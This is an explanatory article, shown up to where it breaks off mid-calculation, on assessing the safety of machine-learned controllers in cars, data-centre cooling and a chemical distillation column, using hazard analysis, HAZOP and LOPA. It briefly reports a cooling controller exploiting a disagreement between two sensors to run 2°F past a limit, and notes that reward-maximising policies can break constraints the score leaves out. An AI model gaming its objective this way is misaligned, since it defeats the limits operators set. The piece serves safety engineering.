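# Assessing the safety of learned controllers in the physical systems they drive

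## What a learned controller is and why its risk depends on its setting

A learned controller is a machine-learned model that reads sensors and operates actuators (motors, valves, brakes, pumps) to meet an objective its designers chose. Engineers have connected such models to cooling systems, a distillation column, insulin pumps, aircraft, robot arms and cars. A bad command may waste some electricity or kill someone, depending mostly on the equipment that receives it.

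Safety engineering is much older than machine learning and can work extremely well. In 2022 commercial jets had a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights, so a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years, on average, before being in a fatal accident. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a National Academies report by an expert committee, gives this figure and examines what happens to established safety methods when part of a machine has learned its behaviour from data. The report describes the field as of the end of 2024, so some of its numbers for particular models will be out of date, but its account of the engineering problem does not depend on them.

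### The loop, the control law and the policy

Every controller of this kind works in a loop. Sensors measure the controlled system, meaning the physical equipment and its surroundings. The controller turns the measurements into a command, and an actuator carries it out. Engineers call the loop closed because each action changes the system and therefore the next measurements.

Take a car that has to stay in its lane. In a conventional design an engineer writes the control law by hand, and a simple one fits on a line:

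steering angle = −k₁ × (distance from lane centre) − k₂ × (heading error)

The two constants have a plain physical meaning. With a model of the car, the engineer can work out which combinations of constants and speed let the car settle back to the centre and which make it swing wider and wider until it leaves the road.

A learned controller has the same job, and its policy is also a map from observations to actions: action = π(observation; θ). But a training algorithm produces the map, by adjusting the model's numerical parameters, θ, to improve a score. A network that reads camera images may have millions of these parameters. In supervised learning, the score might measure how closely the network's steering matches a human driver's on recorded journeys. In reinforcement learning, the model learns by trial and error, often in simulation, and the score is the total reward it collects over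 time. Both methods give engineers behaviour they could not have written down, such as a rule for turning raw pixels into a steering angle, but engineers can no longer check that behaviour by calculation on paper. The National Academies note that reinforcement learning can find very effective controllers for complicated machines, but that those controllers can also behave unstably and crash.

The closed loop can make small errors grow, because each output affects the next input. Suppose the recorded journeys came from a careful driver who never strayed from the middle of the lane. One slightly wrong output moves the car to the left. The camera now shows a view that is rare in the recordings, so the next output is less reliable and the car may drift further. Engineers miss this build-up when they measure the error rate on stored images one at a time.

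### How a controller can meet its objective and still do harm

Designers set the controller's objective (a target, a reward or an order of priorities) before deployment. The controller does not revise that objective in use, so it will not add anything the designers left out.

Leveson (2012), in *Engineering a Safer World*, separates a system's mission from the constraints on how it may carry out that mission. A chemical plant can make its product with perfect reliability, and so meet its goal, while breaking a constraint by leaking toxins into the neighbourhood. Her best-known example is the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines once sensors in the landing legs signalled touchdown. Every part met its specification, but the legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded, which was normal for that hardware, and the software cut the engines about 40 metres above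 the surface.

The *STPA Handbook*, a guide to hazard analysis by Leveson and Thomas (2018), describes a less serious case. A car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. Cars parked on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled the rental cars during crossings, and they blocked the ferries until tow trucks could pull them ashore.

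People wrote those rules by hand, so machine learning did not create the problem. Training probably makes it worse, though, because the algorithm searches for the behaviour that scores highest, and breaking a constraint left out of the score carries no penalty. If a steering policy earns a point for every second it spends near the lane centre, a policy that stays there while driving straight through a pedestrian crossing gets full marks. A penalty for collisions helps, but the designers have to choose its size, and if it is large enough, the best policy may be to stay parked. Safety constraints also conflict with each other, as in Leveson's example of a train door that must stay shut unless the train is standing at a platform, but must open anywhere in an emergency.

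### Hazard, risk and safe state

Safety engineers distinguish between "hazard" and "risk", which mean much the same in everyday speech. Leveson and Thomas define a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. A plant that releases poison gas is in a hazardous state even on a day when the wind carries the gas out to sea. Hazards are defined this way to focus on what designers can control, which in this case is the release but not the wind. For the lane-keeping car, the hazard is that the car leaves its lane, and a wrong angle from the network is only one possible cause.

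Risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is. No machine has zero risk, so the National Academies call a system safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates in that context. For example, people accept more risk from an aircraft in military service than from the same aircraft in commercial service. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, defines risk as arising from the equipment under control or from that equipment's interaction with its control system, as quoted by Johnson in *IEC 61508 (Definitions)*. Software with no equipment attached has no risk in this sense.

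A safe state is a condition in which harm is unlikely and into which operators or automatic devices can put the system when something goes wrong. *Functional safety*, a guidance page from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes the usual industrial arrangement, in which sensors and logic detect a dangerous condition and valves or similar devices then move the plant to its safe state. The plant stops doing its job when this happens. Leveson counts this among the cases where safety and reliability conflict, since a machine that shuts down at every possible problem is safe but unreliable.

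### The steps of an assessment

The National Academies describe the usual steps of a functional safety assessment, the standard procedure for equipment of this kind. For a van that a learned network steers around a fenced yard, the steps would be roughly as follows.

1. Analysts find the hazards. They begin with the losses they want to avoid, such as a crushed worker, and list the states that could lead there: the van leaves its marked path, or it moves while somebody is inside the fence.
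2. They rate each risk by likelihood and severity. In many industries the rating also yields an integrity level, a grade for how dependable the protective function has to be.
3. They set requirements. Leveson and Thomas do this by inverting the hazard, which here gives "the van must not move while anybody is inside the fence", and by adding what must happen if the hazard occurs anyway.
4. Engineers build safeguards, for instance a gate switch that cuts the motor, a speed limiter, or a run-time monitor, which is a separate component that checks the controller and can overrule it.
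5. A separate team verifies that the van meets the requirements and validates that they were the right requirements. Developers often gather the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use.
6. The operator monitors the van in service and reopens the assessment when something changes.

The gate switch and the speed limiter work regardless of what the network does. An assessor could assume that the network steers at random and still conclude that nobody will get hurt, so long as the fence holds and the switch cuts the motor. Most of the difficulty with learned controllers arises when safety depends on what the network does.

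### One network in three places

The table compares three uses of the same steering network, with identical parameters: in a toy car in a living room, in the van in its yard and in a passenger car on a public road. The table's inputs are invented for illustration. The fourth row assumes that the network holds a heading 2 degrees off and nothing corrects it.

| | Toy car | Van in a fenced yard | Car on a public road |
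|---|---|---|---|
| Mass and speed | 2 kg, 2 m/s | 1,500 kg, 3 m/s | 1,500 kg, 25 m/s |
| Energy of motion | 4 joules | 6,750 joules | about 470,000 joules |
| People within reach | The family, at no real danger | None while the gate is shut | Passengers, other drivers, pedestrians |
| Time to correct the error | About 29 s to a wall 2 m away | About 48 s to a fence 5 m away | About 1 s to a lane edge 0.85 m away |
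| Safe state | Motor off | Motor off | Stopped clear of traffic, which takes driving to reach |
| Surroundings | One room | Mapped and controlled | Open to anything |
| Who can intervene | Anyone, by hand | Anyone with the stop button | An attentive driver, if there is one |

Energy grows with the square of speed, and so does braking distance. With half a second's delay and firm braking at 6 m/s², the van stops in a little over 2 metres and the car in about 65. A machine can only hurt people within its reach, so a fence can do more for safety than a better network. The yard van carries well over a thousand times the energy of the toy, but its written safety case may still be easier to make, because the fence and the switch are simple and engineers know how to test them.

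The power to intervene should be assessed together with the time available to correct an error. A supervisor with a stop button is a safeguard when there are 48 seconds to use it. With only one second, the supervisor must already be watching with hands ready, which people do badly. The National Academies cite studies in which human monitoring broke down as tasks grew more complex and as one person had to supervise more robots. The levels of driving automation published by SAE International, an engineering society, also depend on whether a person must be ready to intervene. At Level 2 the driver must stay engaged and ready to take over, while at Level 4 the car needs no human help within defined limits.

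On a motorway, switching off a car's motor creates a new hazard by leaving the car stationary in fast traffic. To reach safety, the car has to keep driving for a while, possibly using the component that has just gone wrong. The problem is worse for an aircraft in flight.

The National Academies distinguish between surroundings that are closed worlds, which designers have fully mapped and modelled, and open worlds, where the system will encounter things nobody anticipated. A yard with a locked gate is close to a closed world, while a public road is the standard example of an open one.

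A rough formula shows how the pieces fit together:

expected harm per hour = λ × q × S

Here λ is how often the controller makes a serious error, q is the chance that such an error ends in harm, and S is how bad the harm is. Training changes λ, while the setting determines S and most of q. Suppose the network makes one serious steering error per 100 hours, and the public will tolerate one serious injury per 10 million hours. On the road, q can then be at most 1 in 100,000, so everything around the network must keep all but one in 100,000 of these errors from causing harm. In the living room, S is close to zero, so the errors don't need to be caught.

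The three factors in the formula are not independent, because an open setting also raises λ by presenting inputs that training never covered. Within the same setting, risk still depends heavily on the model. For example, two companies that run driverless cars on the same streets can have very different crash records.

Participants at a US National Science Foundation workshop reached a similar view in *Science of Safe AI* (2025). They agreed that the same action can be a minor nuisance in one context and a catastrophe in another. A robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of a person who needs assistance. They added that scale matters too, since one bad driver does less damage than a fleet of vehicles that all choose the same unsafe action because of a fault in their shared software.

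### Why learned components strain the assessment

On the road the assessor has to know something about λ, and the usual ways of finding out work poorly.

It is hard to write requirements for a learned component. An engineer can write down what a gate switch must do and test the switch against that description, but nobody has managed to define, in terms of pixels, what it means for a picture to contain a pedestrian. The training examples serve as the specification instead, and it always has gaps because no one can collect every possible image. Safety then depends on the assumption that an input between two training examples will get an output between theirs. The National Academies propose that designers should at least specify how much data each component needs and along which dimensions it must vary (weather, light, the size and speed of other vehicles), and that a separate team should draw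 up its own test data. Mathematical proof offers little help with vision so far. The National Academies judged verification methods to be orders of magnitude behind the perception models in use, so designers have to rely on testing.

Testing finds errors at rates that safety engineers do not normally accept. The National Academies compare the 97.0 percent accuracy of a leading classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with an error rate of 10⁻⁹, which they give as a common baseline for safety-critical systems. The comparison is loose because ImageNet accuracy is measured per picture, while the baseline covers failures of a whole system. A car's camera takes many pictures a second, so one misclassified frame seldom matters, although neighbouring frames look alike and tend to be misclassified together. The gap of seven orders of magnitude is wide enough to remain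 after a generous allowance for these differences.

Some of these errors come from a poor signal, as in fog or at long range. Others come from learning, because training favours common cases over rare ones, human annotators mislabel images, and models learn accidental patterns. One system meant to tell bears from dogs treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, its perception software had switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and the braking came late.

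Even a good test score applies only to the conditions of the test. Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the inputs it receives in use. The National Academies trace it to three causes. The training data may have missed part of the intended conditions; the data may have come from a simulator that differs from reality; or cases that were rare in training may become common, as when a hospital with a different mix of patients adopts a medical imaging model. In drone racing, a policy trained by reinforcement learning beat the Swiss champion by half a second. When the organisers changed the track slightly, the human pilots won easily, although nothing had broken and the policy was still as good as before on the old track.

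People can also produce bad inputs on purpose. In 2018 researchers put specially designed stickers on stop signs and caused a vision model to classify them as speed limit signs. On RobustBench, a public benchmark for resistance to such manipulation, models had not got much beyond 70 percent accuracy under attack when the committee wrote. The risk again depends on the setting, because anyone can walk up to a stop sign, but an attacker has to get past the fence to put a sticker up in the yard.

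The natural answer to most of these problems is to restrict where the controller operates. A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions for which engineers designed it, such as places, speeds and weather. A car's ODD might be motorways in daylight and good weather. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) point out that the range of a single ODD parameter is often obvious, but the connections between parameters are almost impossible to define beforehand, for instance where they depend on the weather. Their method derives the ODD from recorded data instead of an expert's list.

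The system then needs a way to detect when it leaves its ODD. Satellite positioning can establish that the car is on a motorway, but judging light and fog takes a camera and, very likely, another learned model, which makes its own errors. Fog may degrade the images that both the steering network and the detector rely on, so both can fail at once. Designers can train the detector on examples from just outside the ODD and make it more sensitive, but it will then raise more false alarms, and on a motorway a false alarm may cause an unnecessary stop in traffic. Christensen and colleagues left neural-network detectors out of their method because such a detector would need its own training, assurance and ODD.

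The National Academies concede that nobody can check before deployment whether the training data vary in all the ways that unfamiliar situations will, which is the central assumption here. They recommend an outer loop in which operators collect the unfamiliar situations that arise in service and retrain the model on them. When the system first meets such a situation, they recommend caution. A car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down, which gives it more time and lets the camera get a better picture as it moves closer. This works because slowing down usually makes a car safer, whereas an aeroplane that slows down too much stalls.

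## Cooling a data centre

Data centre operators can nearly always choose caution by running the cooling harder and paying for the extra electricity. Servers turn almost all the power they draw into heat. Chillers and cooling towers make cold water, pumps carry it to the server halls, and fans blow air over the cold pipes and past the machines. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put cooling at 30 to 40 percent of a typical data centre's energy use. Operators want to cut that share without overheating the servers.

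### From advice to direct control

Google's AI laboratory DeepMind began with a model that only produced recommendations, which staff could accept or reject. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks trained on records from thousands of sensors to predict power usage effectiveness, the ratio of the total energy a building uses to the energy its computers use. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation would not take the plant past its operating limits. In live tests, the energy used for cooling fell by 40 percent.

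There is little published evidence for that number beyond a chart of one day on which Google turned the recommendations on and then off. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), Lazic and colleagues criticised the claim in 2018 for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

Operators found the recommendations too laborious to carry out by hand, so Google let the system set the equipment itself. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that it ran in several data centres. Every five minutes it read the sensors, predicted the effect of many possible settings and sent the best one to the plant. The improvement over past performance rose from 12 percent at launch to about 30 percent nine months later. The 2018 figure measures energy per unit of cooling delivered, and Google had deliberately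 confined the system to a narrow operating range, so it does not represent a decline from the earlier 40 percent. One operator was struck that the system had learned to exploit winter weather by making colder water than usual.

### Trials in other buildings

The best-designed trials took place outside data centres. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) tested a controller called BCOOLER on the chiller plants of a university campus and of a block with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. BCOOLER chose twelve settings every five minutes, and its reward was the negative of the energy used.

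Each trial lasted three months. BCOOLER and the ordinary rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days, so both ran in similar weather. The researchers discarded the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. BCOOLER saved about 9 percent at one site and 13 percent at the other. The rule-based controller had already been tuned, so the savings compared with an average plant would probably be larger. But the trials ran between the hot and cold seasons, and BCOOLER saved least when it was hot and the load was high, so savings in midsummer may be smaller.

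*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats these trials as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout, and does not count Google's data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning. But Luo and colleagues, many of them from DeepMind and Google, describe their core algorithm as similar to Google's.

Zhan and colleagues later trained a policy entirely on past operating records and ran it for more than 2,000 hours in a commercial data centre in China during 2024. The operator let it control 4 of the 11 cooling units in a server room, then 6, then all 11. The ratio of cooling energy to server energy fell by 14 to 21 percent, and the aisles that supply the servers with cold air stayed below their 25°C limit, including during a 14-day run. The cooling energy in that ratio excludes the chillers. The policy saved energy by slowing the fans and opening the cold-water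 valves slightly wider, so the chillers may have used more energy, offsetting a little of the saving.

The reward in this system contains a penalty for heat:

penalty = ln(1 + exp(T − limit))

The penalty for overheating is about 0.007 at five degrees below the air temperature limit, 0.69 at the limit, and about 5 at five degrees above it. The designers multiply the penalty by a constant and weigh it against fan power, so the formula discourages overheating without forbidding it. On a small test rig with 22 servers, two rival learning methods used less energy but let the air exceed its limit. The researchers built the rig because commercial operators would not tolerate such overheating. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) cites the same concern as the reason for training in a simulator rather than on live equipment.

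### What happens to a command before it reaches the plant

BCOOLER's safeguards are the easiest to follow because Luo and colleagues published them in detail.

The first safeguard is a set of 59 rules that limit each action. For example, a chiller's target temperature must lie between 40 and 52°F (about 4 to 11°C), and at least one chilled-water pump must run. The program generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings that all obey the rules, so the limits hold whatever the networks have learned. An assessor can therefore assume that the networks choose at random, as with the van in its yard, and look for the worst combination the rules allow. They permit turning every chiller off, which suits a cold day but not a hot one. Luo and colleagues left the number of chillers to hand-written rules, because a chiller should not switch on and off more than once in two hours and the networks predicted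 only 15 minutes ahead.

The next step removes uncertain actions. Ten networks predict what each combination will do to 24 measured quantities, such as water temperature. They have the same design but different starting parameters, so they tend to disagree about situations that are rare in the data. A combination survives only if

average prediction + standard deviation of the ten predictions ≤ limit

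Suppose the limit is 45°F. A setting with an average prediction of 44.5°F and a standard deviation of 0.3°F passes, while one with an average of 44.2°F and a standard deviation of 1.0°F fails because its prediction is less certain. BCOOLER usually picks the passing setting with the lowest predicted energy use, after a similar adjustment for uncertainty. In 5 percent of decisions, it tries a promising setting with less certain predictions, to learn from the result.

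One standard deviation is a small margin, because a setting right at the cut-off would break the limit about one time in six if the networks' errors followed a normal distribution of that width. The filter also misses errors that all ten networks share. Early versions of the model ignored the settings, because the old controller had rarely varied them and the networks could predict well without them. Ten such networks would agree with one another but be useless for choosing an action. The engineers caught the fault in a separate test by changing one setting, such as the number of chillers, and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling experts expected.

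A command that passes the AI system's checks then goes to the local control system. At Google, the AI system checked each command against a list of constraints written by the operators before sending it from the cloud, and the local system then checked it against its own constraints. In the commercial buildings, the building management system could alter an unsafe command before passing it on. The learned controller chose only targets, and conventional controllers were responsible for reaching them.

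If all this fails, the plant returns to its ordinary controller, which makes a good backup because it has already run the plant. The switch happened automatically when BCOOLER broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount or found no permitted action. The researchers and Trane, the company that supplied the building management system, could also switch BCOOLER off at any time, and a person had to switch it back on. Gamble and Gao describe a similar arrangement at Google, with a gradual handover so that the equipment did not change state suddenly.

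These safeguards did not prevent every violation. BCOOLER stayed within its 24 measured limits most of the time, about as often as the ordinary controller did. Luo and colleagues deliberately accepted small violations, which is reasonable only if the plant has time to recover.

### How long a mistake takes to do harm

A simple heat balance gives that time:

time to harm = temperature margin × heat capacity ÷ cooling shortfall

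If a data hall needs 50 MJ of heat to warm by one kelvin and its cooling falls 1 MW short, it warms by 0.02 K a second, or 1.2 K a minute. A margin of 10 K then lasts a little over eight minutes.

A controller that acts every five minutes has roughly one chance to correct a mistake before the hall reaches its temperature limit. If the shortfall begins just after a sensor snapshot, the hall is 6 K warmer by the next one. BCOOLER had up to a minute to compute a command, and by the end of that minute the rise is 7.2 K, which leaves just over two minutes for the equipment to respond. If that command is wrong, the next one arrives 11 minutes after the shortfall began, when the hall is already 3 K past its limit. The ordinary controller and the alarms therefore matter more than the learned controller's ability to correct itself. An alarm set at a rise of 3 K would sound after two and a half minutes,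 leaving almost six to switch back to the ordinary controller.

The result depends heavily on the inputs, which are invented here for illustration.

| Case | Shortfall | Heat capacity | Warming | Time to use up 10 K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hall above | 1 MW | 50 MJ/K | 1.2 K/min | 8.3 min |
| Same hall, action limits cap the shortfall | 0.25 MW | 50 MJ/K | 0.3 K/min | 33 min |
| Only the air in a 5,000 m³ hall absorbs heat | 1 MW | 6 MJ/K | 10 K/min | 1 min |
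| One liquid-cooled rack with 200 litres of water | 0.12 MW | 0.84 MJ/K | 8.6 K/min | 70 s |

The second row shows that capping how wrong a command can be also gives more time before the hall reaches its temperature limit. The third shows why the heat capacity should be treated with caution. Air holds very little heat, so a figure of 50 MJ/K depends on water, metal and concrete absorbing most of it, which they do more slowly than the air warms. The air beside a busy rack may reach its limit well before the hall as a whole does.

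When the margin runs out, servers slow down or switch off. This costs money and interrupts services, but it seldom injures anyone, unless the servers run something like an emergency call system. A light assessment can therefore suffice. The operator can check the limits and the switch-back, try the controller on part of the plant and watch the thermometers, as the Chinese data centre did. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid-cooling controllers, includes a slightly more careful plan. Engineers first run the controller in "shadow mode", logging its commands without carrying them out, and then let it control a non-critical part of the equipment under supervision.

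### Liquid cooling in 2026

Learned cooling control has since moved to the data centres that train and run AI models. Phaidra, a Seattle company, grew out of the Google work, and its chief executive, Jim Gao, co-wrote both of the Google accounts. Phaidra (2026) tested a reinforcement learning agent on production clusters of NVIDIA chips, including some at the cloud company CoreWeave, and Phaidra and CoreWeave are now extending it across CoreWeave's liquid-cooled sites. Other firms are at an earlier stage. Honeywell is piloting a building-control platform with AI agents at an NVIDIA campus, according to Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (2026). Published evidence from working plants is still scarce, and *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a survey, finds that it has not kept pace with the development of algorithms.

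These sites have less time to react. Thousands of chips can go from idle to full power within seconds, but a conventional controller responds only once the coolant warms, a delay that Phaidra puts at three to five minutes. Phaidra's agent reads the electrical power going into the racks and adjusts the cooling within ten seconds, before most of the heat has reached the coolant sensors. In the company's tests, this cut temperature overshoot by 75 to 80 percent. NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* explains that liquid cools every component in the company's Rubin generation of hardware, which has no fans. The air in the hall therefore no longer provides reserve cooling.

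Operators used to over-cool their halls as a buffer against these spikes. Phaidra proposes to use the steadier temperatures to run the coolant warmer, which saves energy but reduces the margin. The chips then depend partly on the learned controller to stay within their limits. If it fails during a surge, the ordinary controller may respond too slowly to compensate. The chips still protect themselves by slowing down, so the likely harm remains lost computing time, but an assessor should now test the ordinary controller at the warmer setting before treating it as a full backup.

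Operators can also handle some dangerous events without learned control. For coolant leaks, NVIDIA (2026) supplies preset policies that base the response on the leak's location and the number of devices affected, and the building management system operates the valves and power circuits.

### The same controller in a hospital

Luo and colleagues designed BCOOLER to be easy to move between buildings. For each building, engineers write a configuration that lists the sensors, permitted actions, objective and constraints. In an operating theatre, safety would depend mostly on that list.

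The building managers in the trials had never written out their constraints in this form, and the list contained mistakes. The mistakes people noticed were often overly tight constraints, because these left BCOOLER with no permitted action or stopped it from doing things the old controller did routinely. A missing constraint is harder to notice because it causes neither problem, and the controller saves more energy.

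In an operating theatre, the missing constraint could be air pressure. Besides cooling the room, ventilation there dilutes airborne contamination and, in most theatres, keeps the pressure above that of the corridor so that dirty air stays out. A policy that learned to slow the fans, as the one in China did, could hold the right temperature while letting bacteria in. Thermometers would not detect the problem, and an infection might appear only days later. The eight-minute calculation does not help, because it measures the time to a different harm. Trying uncertain settings in 5 percent of decisions would also mean experimenting during surgery.

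In a vaccine store, unlike a data centre, running the cooling harder is not a safe precaution. Most refrigerated vaccines must stay between about 2 and 8°C, and freezing ruins many of them, so the unusually cold water that impressed Google's operator would be a hazard. At 5°C the margin is only 3 K in either direction. In one of the commercial buildings, two sensors that should have agreed differed by 2°F (1.1 K). BCOOLER learned to set the chiller 2°F above the limit, because the sensor that defined the limit would still read within it. That sensor may have been the accurate one, but BCOOLER could not verify this. An error of that size hardly matters in an office, but it would use up more than a third of the vaccine store's margin, and spoiled vials can look the same as good ones.

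A hospital could still use a learned controller to run its chillers efficiently, as the block with the clinic did. But it would need fixed limits on airflow, pressure and minimum temperature, and alarms with their own sensors. These safeguards would be more like the independent shutdown systems of a chemical plant than an operator watching a thermometer.

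## A distillation column run by reinforcement learning

Chemical plants have depended on independent shutdown systems for decades, and since 2022 one plant, at Yokkaichi in Japan, has run a learned controller with such systems in place. The plant makes butadiene, a flammable gas used to make synthetic rubber. The butadiene arrives mixed with substances that boil at nearly the same temperature, and a distillation column separates them. Heat at the bottom boils the mixture, the more volatile part rises as vapour, and the rest runs down as liquid.

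Waste heat from earlier stages of the process supplies part of the heat the column needs, and steam supplies the rest. Operators wanted to use as much waste heat as possible while keeping the liquid level in the column steady, because a swinging level can spoil the product. Rain or snow could suddenly upset this balance. Operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep up, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. Yokogawa, the Japanese company that supplied the learned controller, sponsored the article.

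Most automatic loops in a plant use PID (proportional-integral-derivative) control, a formula with three constants:

valve opening = K₁ × error + K₂ × accumulated error + K₃ × rate of change of error

A PID loop adjusts a valve based on the error, which is the gap between a measurement and its target. This works well when one valve governs one measurement, but these two valves together affected level, product quality and steam use. Chai (2026) reports in the Yokogawa presentation *From Automation to Autonomy* that hand-written rules had already failed, as had model predictive control, which plans ahead using a mathematical model of the process.

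### The 35-day test

Yokogawa and JSR, the chemical company that then owned the plant, gave control of the two valves to a reinforcement learning policy. They used Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), an algorithm Yokogawa had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. FKDPP changes the policy in small steps by penalising large departures from the previous version, and it splits a decision about several valves into smaller decisions. According to Chai, training took only 30 to 40 learning cycles.

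The policy did all its trial and error in a simulator of the plant. According to Yokogawa (2022), engineers then ran it on past operating data to see whether it was stable and how it responded to problems. Next they ran it on live data and also asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. If they could not explain the policy's behaviour, they retrained it.

For the next six months the policy only gave advice. Operators reviewed each recommendation and typed the ones they accepted into the plant's control system. This was a stricter trial than the "shadow mode" proposed for data centres, because the accepted commands reached real valves. But operators withheld the rest, which kept the column away from conditions the policy might have created by itself.

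The policy then controlled the valves directly for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Hand-written rules limited its commands, the existing alarms and interlocks (automatic blocks on unsafe operations) stayed active, and operators could switch the policy off. Control Global reports that nobody had to take over and that all the product met its specification.

In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. An off switch is a weaker safeguard if operators feel they need permission to use it.

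### From field test to standard product

JSR's rubber business became ENEOS Materials in April 2022, and the new company formally adopted the controller in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller had stayed stable for almost a year, through outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40°C, and had cut steam use by 40 percent compared with manual control. That figure is relative to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, which may not be all the steam the column consumed. Unlike Luo and colleagues with their chillers, the plant did not alternate between the policy and its operators, so some of the saving may have other causes. In a casebook, METI, the Japanese economy ministry that subsidised the project, expected a more modest labour saving of about 70 person-days a year.

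An ENEOS Materials manager told a Yokogawa conference that by 2026 the controller had run for more than four years without problems related to the model. Yokogawa's accounts differ on whether it was the same model throughout. The company announced in 2023 that the same model stayed in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown, but its case study describes a new, more stable version that went into use after the 2022 shutdown. The accounts may refer to different changes, but an assessor would need to know whether the model changed, because evidence about one version does not automatically apply to the next.

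The method has since spread to a more hazardous process. Yokogawa (2025) reports that several FKDPP agents now control acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. This process uses an amine solution to remove carbon dioxide and highly poisonous hydrogen sulphide from natural gas. Yokogawa again trained the agents in a simulator, then introduced them in three phases. Initial results showed that the process used 10 to 15 percent less amine and steam and about 5 percent less electricity, but a detailed evaluation was still under way.

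In November 2026, Yokogawa made AI control a standard function of CENTUM, its main plant control system (Yokogawa, 2026). Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an article written by AI agents, adds that the learned policy runs inside the same field controller as the ordinary loops. Customers have installed more than 30,000 CENTUM systems since 1975, so many more plants could now try the method, including some with less expert help than Yokkaichi had.

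Nearly all these figures come from Yokogawa and its customers. They are good evidence that a learned policy can run a difficult column for years, but much weaker evidence about rare accidents, which process engineers assess with methods that don't rely on a good operating record.

### Searching for deviations

The first of these methods is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which the chemical industry has used since the 1970s. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure. A team of specialists divides the plant into parts, called nodes, and lists the attributes of each, such as flow or pressure. It then combines every attribute with guide words ("no", "more", "less", "early") to produce deviations such as "more flow". For each deviation that makes sense, the team records possible causes, consequences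 and safeguards.

A few lines for the column might look like this. The entries are illustrative and do not come from the Yokkaichi study.

| Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| More heat | Both waste-heat valves open too far | Pressure rises and the column may rupture | High-pressure shutdown, relief valve |
| Less heat | Waste-heat valves close before steam can compensate | Poor separation, product off specification | Temperature alarm, product analysis |
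| More level | Bottom outlet partly blocked | Liquid obstructs the rising vapour | High-level alarm |
| No change in reading | Level sensor stuck | Controller corrects an error that isn't there | Comparison with a second sensor |

HAZOP is based on the assumption that problems arise only when something departs from the design intent. This is hard to apply to a learned policy's valve movements, because nobody specified what they should be, and at Yokkaichi the surprising ones may have produced the savings. The team can still apply the guide words to level, pressure and temperature, where the intended range is known, and treat "more heat" as a deviation whatever caused it.

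This does not explain how a learned component might cause one. Qi and colleagues extend HAZOP to two further levels, the process that produced the model and the inside of the model. Their example is an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and a neural network to find its dock. For the whole vehicle, they trace an erratic path to causes such as missing camera data or a misclassified object. For the development process, they trace poor accuracy to mislabelled images or incomplete data, and also consider deliberate data poisoning. Inside the model, they look at faults such as unsuitable layer settings.

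Some guide words take on new meanings, so "less" means too little data instead of too little water. Others are new, including "invalid", "incapable" (for data that nobody can label) and "perturbed" (for data that an attacker has altered). For the column, "incomplete simulator" might lead the team to ask whether the simulated weather included heavy snow. Completeness is a pressing question for Yokogawa's newer workflow because its simulator is itself learned from two years of a plant's records (PTQ's *Refining India 2025*, 2025), and two years may contain no serious emergency.

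The extension is far from a finished method. Qi and colleagues concede that experts choose guide words subjectively, and that their way of linking the levels works only in the ideal case where the same guide words appear at every level. Their example also leaves out the vehicle's reinforcement learning component, the part most like the controller at Yokkaichi.

### Counting the layers of protection

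A HAZOP produces a list of scenarios, and layers of protection analysis (LOPA) then estimates whether each has enough safeguards. The analyst starts with how often the initial failure happens and multiplies by the probability that each independent layer fails when needed:

accident frequency = demand frequency × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × …

PFD stands for probability of failure on demand, where a demand is an occasion when the protection has to act. A layer counts only if it can stop the accident by itself and does not share a likely cause of failure with the initial event or with another layer.

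One of these layers is usually a safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors, logic and valves. It carries out safety functions, such as cutting off the heat when pressure passes a fixed limit. Unlike the monitors that switch controllers in flight, it does not have to keep the equipment working, because a column can normally stop.

Process engineers rate the reliability of such a function by its safety integrity level (SIL). At SIL 1, the function fails on between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 demands. Each higher level is ten times stricter, up to SIL 4, which process plants very rarely use.

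Suppose the accident is a ruptured column, and the company will tolerate it once in 100,000 years. The ordinary control system lets the pressure rise too far 0.1 times a year, and a relief valve fails to open 1 time in 100. The numbers are illustrative. The safety function must then satisfy

0.1 × 0.01 × PFD = 0.00001, so PFD = 0.01

It may fail on 1 demand in 100, the strictest end of SIL 1. If a learned controller takes over and causes one demand a year, the sum becomes

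1 × 0.01 × PFD = 0.00001, so PFD = 0.001

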